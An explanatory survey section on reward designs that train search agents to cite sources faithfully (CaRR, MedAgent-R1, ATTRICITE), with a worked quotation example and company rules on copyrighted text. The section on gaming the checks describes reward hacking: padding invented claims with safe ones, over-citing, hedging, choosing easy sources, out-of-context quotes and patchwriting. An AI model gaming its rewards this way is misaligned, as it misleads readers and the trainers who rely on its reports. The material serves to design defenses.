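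Before training starts, a language model splits each question into single facts with blanks for the names the agent has to find. Suppose the question is "In which city was the architect born who designed the opera house in the host city of the 2000 Summer Olympics?" It contains three facts:

- [City] hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics.
- [Architect] designed the opera house in [city].
- [Architect] was born in [answer].

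When the agent has finished, CaRR scores its final response in three steps:

1. A model judge checks which blanks the response fills in by name. A fact goes forward only if all of its blanks have names.
2. Software collects what the agent read on the pages it cited, and the judge decides whether this text supports each fact.
3. Software starts at the final answer and follows the names that supported facts share. A fact earns credit only if this chain reaches it.

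The score is the share of facts that earn credit. CaRR combines it with the outcome reward as follows:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

$R_o$ is the outcome reward. $\hat{R}_r$ is the share of credited facts, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.3. The table shows the reward for four possible responses, assuming the best attempt earned credit for all three facts.

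| Response | Facts credited | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, with no explanation | 0 of 3 | 0.7 |
| Copenhagen; names Sydney and Jørn Utzon, but no cited page says who designed the opera house | 1 of 3 | 0.8 |
| Copenhagen; names both and cites support for all three facts | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
| Aalborg, where Utzon grew up | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The second response has support for two facts, the Olympics and Utzon's birthplace. But without the fact about the opera house, nothing links Sydney to Utzon, so only the birthplace counts. When Zhang and colleagues removed this check, agents learned to earn credit with names that fitted a single fact but were unrelated to the answer. The smaller of their two models then averaged 31.9% on four tests of difficult searches, down from 36.6%.

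Because $R_o$ multiplies both terms, a wrong answer gets no reward, however good its citations. The training method makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average for its group. If wrong answers were rewarded for good citations, one could score above average when most attempts at a question fail, and training would then make it more likely. Rewarding evidence in wrong answers as well lowered the smaller model's average to 27.1%, which was worse than training with the outcome reward alone.

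With the text limit used in training, CaRR outperformed the outcome reward by an average of 5.1 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 2.6 points for one with 30 billion. Doubling the limit to allow more searching raised the gains to 8.0 and 6.0 points. Agents trained with the outcome reward alone had learned to settle on an answer after checking only a few clues, so the higher limit helped them little.

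Agents trained with CaRR were still not thorough. On a set of questions with about ten facts each, the larger model earned credit for 5.2 facts on average, compared with 4.0 under the outcome reward. The judge's decisions matched a human reviewer's on 95.1% of 164 facts.

CaRR does not reward correct citation placement. The judge looks at all the cited pages together, so a response could attach every citation to the wrong sentence without losing credit. It could also copy its whole explanation from those pages without quotation marks and not be penalized.

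### MedAgent-R1: no credit for an unsupported explanation

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) checks each claim against its own citations. The paper describes a seven-billion-parameter medical agent that searches clinical guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, then writes a short explanation with numbered citations and an answer. Chen, Zhang and Cai first trained the agent on good examples, then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that rewarded only correct answers and one that also required the citations to support the claims.

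| | Examples only | Answer rewarded | Answer and support rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Claims with no citation or an unsupportive one (%) | 16.5 | 31.8 | 4.7 |
| Accuracy lost with irrelevant passages (points) | 8.4 | 5.2 | 16.6 |
| Textual overlap with the evidence (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Rewarding only the answer made the agent more accurate but nearly doubled the share of claims without proper support. In one example, it correctly recommended a diabetes drug but wrote that the drug had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. In the trial, the drug reduced those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. The agent had not retrieved the trial, so the figure came from memory.

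The third row gives stronger evidence that the agent trained only on answers was ignoring its sources. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with passages about other questions, this agent lost just 5.2 points, so it must have been answering mostly from memory. The agent trained on support as well lost 16.6 points, which suggests that it relied on the passages. That reliance is also a weakness, because with irrelevant passages it was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the agent trained only on answers.

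The full reward is

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that found something relevant, and $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a small penalty for each search. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim follows from a passage it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. Otherwise, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and the gate $g$ falls from 1 to 0, which cancels the credit for a correct answer.

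An agent that answers correctly after two relevant searches earns about 1.6 if its claims score 0.9 on average and all pass. If one claim fails, it earns slightly less than zero. A reward based only on the answer would be the same for both responses.

Removing the gate while keeping $r_{\text{faith}}$ raised the share of unsupported claims from 4.7% to 12.8%. Other developers add citation quality to the total reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives it a weight of 0.2, alongside 0.5 for content, 0.2 for format and 0.1 for searching, so an agent that wrote good reports with useless citations could still earn most of the reward.

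MedAgent-R1's reward does not discourage copying, which is a safe way to pass the gate. Even so, the agent's overlap with the evidence rose only from 0.31 to 0.34, where 1 would be an exact copy, and 78% of 50 sampled explanations combined several passages. But these results come from one small model, and another trained with the same reward could copy more.

### ATTRICITE: only papers the agent has found

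ATTRICITE deals with the narrower problem of choosing a reference. The agent gets a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed and has to find the cited paper. It has five actions to search the Semantic Scholar catalogue, inspect the results and pick a paper. The reward is 1 if it picks the cited paper and 0 otherwise.

The agent can pick only a paper that its searches have returned, so it can't invent one. The software around the model enforces this rule, so it applied to the untrained model too.

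Training mostly improved the model's searching. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 350 examples, and its accuracy on 299 new passages rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. The right paper appeared in its search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%. When the paper appeared, the model picked it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Accuracy also rose on biomedical passages, from 42.9% to 54.1%, although the training examples were all from computer science. A larger open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% without this training.

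Matching the author's choice of paper doesn't show that the paper supports the claim. Choi and colleagues treat that choice as correct, but authors make mistakes, as Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. Training an agent to reproduce authors' choices rewards it for repeating their mistakes and withholds the reward when it finds a better paper.

### Four answers from one sentence

A constructed example shows what these rewards miss. Suppose that a local history by someone called Marlow contains this sentence: "The harbour froze so hard that carters drove their horses across to the island." Four answers use it, and all of them cite Marlow:

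- **Marked quotation:** "The harbour froze so hard that carters drove their horses across to the island" (Marlow).
- **Unmarked copy:** The harbour froze so hard that carters drove their horses across to the island (Marlow).
- **Paraphrase:** Carters could reach the island with their horses over the frozen harbour (Marlow).
- **Misquotation:** "The harbour froze so hard that carters drove their horses over to the island" (Marlow).

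The unmarked copy credits Marlow for the information but not the wording, which many teachers and editors would treat as plagiarism. The misquotation changes "across" to "over".

In the table, overlap is the share of an answer's three-word runs that also occur in Marlow's sentence. The overlap penalty is 1 minus the overlap, so higher is better in both columns. The support judge checks whether the cited sentence backs the answer. The exact check searches the source for any text inside quotation marks.

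| Answer | Overlap reward | Overlap penalty | Support judge | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked quotation | 1.00 | 0.00 | Pass | Pass |
| Unmarked copy | 1.00 | 0.00 | Pass | Nothing to check |
| Paraphrase | 0.00 | 1.00 | Pass | Nothing to check |
| Misquotation | 0.75 | 0.25 | Pass | **Fail** |

Neither the overlap reward nor the overlap penalty distinguishes the marked quotation from the unmarked copy, because the words are the same. The penalty is even smaller for the misquotation than for the accurate quotation, since changing a word reduces the overlap. The overlap reward ranks the accurate quotation higher, but one wrong word in a 100-word quotation would lower the score only from 1.00 to about 0.97.

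The support judge passes all four answers. CaRR and MedAgent-R1 use this kind of check, so neither could train a model to mark what it copies or to copy it correctly. MedAgent-R1 would, however, reject a copy with no citation. GopherCite's reward model has a similar limitation because it was trained to judge support, while software handled the exactness of quotes.

The exact check catches the misquotation but not the unmarked copy, which contains no quotation to check. Failing every answer without a quotation would not help, because it would also fail the paraphrase.

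What works is to treat the text inside and outside the quotation marks differently. Inside, every word should match the source. Outside, no long run of words should. A reward could combine the two checks with the support judge:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \times S \times Q \times U$$

$S$ is 1 if the cited source supports the answer, $Q$ is 1 if all marked text is exact, and $U$ is 1 if the unmarked text shares no run of more than, say, eight words with any page the agent has read. Each is 0 otherwise. If the answer is correct, the marked quotation and the paraphrase score 1, while the unmarked copy and the misquotation score 0.

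The checks for $Q$ and $U$ are ordinary text searches, so they would add little computation to training. $Q$ should allow an ellipsis or a bracketed change, and $U$ should ignore names, titles and fixed expressions, which a writer can repeat without quotation marks. The eight-word limit is arbitrary, and a short but striking phrase may deserve credit.

This reward favors neither quoting nor paraphrasing. That seems right for a check on honesty, since both can be honest, but developers would need another way to teach a model which one suits a question.

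### How an agent could game the checks

Reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more likely, including tricks. The simplest trick is to pad an invented claim with safe ones, which works if the reward averages over claims. Nine claims that score 0.95 for support and one that scores 0.05 still average 0.86. MedAgent-R1 prevents this by setting a minimum score for every claim.

Citing more pages also makes it more likely that one of them supports a claim, so CaRR counts at most 20 web addresses per response. This limit is loose, since the trained agents cited only about four pages on average. MedAgent-R1's penalty for each search serves the same purpose, but removing it raised unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%.

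An agent could still fill an answer with exact but useless quotations, each of which would pass $S$, $Q$ and $U$. Developers could penalize every quoted word, but that would also discourage long quotations that a reader needs. It may be better to have people or a model judge how useful the whole answer is, since readers in the study by Worledge and colleagues often complained about the length of quoted answers.

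An agent can also earn credit for support more easily by claiming less. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on support, the agent began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about a point. CaRR is less open to this because it fixes the list of facts in advance, so an agent that leaves out a difficult one loses credit. But the list comes from the question, and a request such as "explain the causes of the war" doesn't contain one. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by having a model collect documents on a topic, then use them to write both the question and the list of points a good answer should cover.

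It is harder to stop an agent from choosing easy sources. A support judge gives the same credit for a careless blog post as for an official record, as long as the page contains the claim, so the reward can teach an agent to look for pages that agree with it. CaRR's outcome reward limits the damage because the final answer must still be correct, but the intermediate facts can come from any source. MedAgent-R1 avoids much of the problem by searching only a chosen collection. On the open web, a reward would need a separate score for the source's reliability, and publication type is only a rough guide to whether a page is right.

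A quotation taken out of context passes both text searches. If a response quoted the usual Corvexin dose exactly but left out the lower dose for kidney disease, it would also pass a judge that reads only the quotation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their support model may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. The model reads at most 512 tokens of a passage, so it misses any caveat that comes later.

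CaRR's judge gets all the text the agent retrieved from the pages it cited, but that may be only a search snippet or the first 10,000 characters. A stricter judge would fetch the whole document and check for text that limits or contradicts the claim. That would slow training, and the judge could still miss something.

An agent can get around a limit on unmarked copying by swapping a word every few words, so that no copied run is long enough to count. Writing teachers call this patchwriting and often treat it as a form of plagiarism. ParaPO may have trained its model to do something similar, since the model seemed to start on memorised passages and then depart from them. A looser comparison that treats synonyms as matches would catch more patchwriting, but it would also flag honest paraphrases of short factual sentences, which can be worded in only a few ways.

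### What developers publish about protected text

A perfect check for plagiarism would not prevent copyright infringement. A model that recited a whole song in quotation marks, with the songwriter's name, would pass $S$, $Q$ and $U$. Developers deal with copyright in separate rules.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that a model "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights". Neither users nor app developers can override this rule. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright, and the model should decline to give the full text and offer to discuss the themes. In another, it should decline to bypass a newspaper's paywall. The rule sets no word limit for quotations. OpenAI updated the October 2025 version quoted here in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model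 Release Notes* does not mention creators' rights.

Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude apps are stricter. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the text that the company adds to every conversation with that model on its website and mobile apps. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) quotes a new passage under which Claude does not reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles "in whole or in part", not even a chorus or the last lines of a poem. Willison points out that Anthropic added the passage within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company, and doubts that this was a coincidence.

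The two companies also differ on text that users supply. Under a rule on restricted content, OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or paraphrase what a user has pasted in, and has them assume the user has the right to provide it. Under its instructions, Claude is also supposed to decline lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song.

Read literally, Anthropic's rule would allow the paraphrase but forbid the marked quotation from Marlow if the book were still under copyright, though reviewers and scholars often quote single sentences. Claude may be more flexible in practice, because the apps also add instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Claude told Willison that these included guidelines on citation, but a model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

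The rule makes an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. This is cautious for the United States, where works published before 1931 were out of copyright by 2026. It is less cautious where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, because a poem published in 1928 could still be in copyright if its author lived until the 1980s. The exception concerns only copyright. Claude may recite a Shakespeare sonnet to anyone who asks, but a user who prints it as their own work is still plagiarising.
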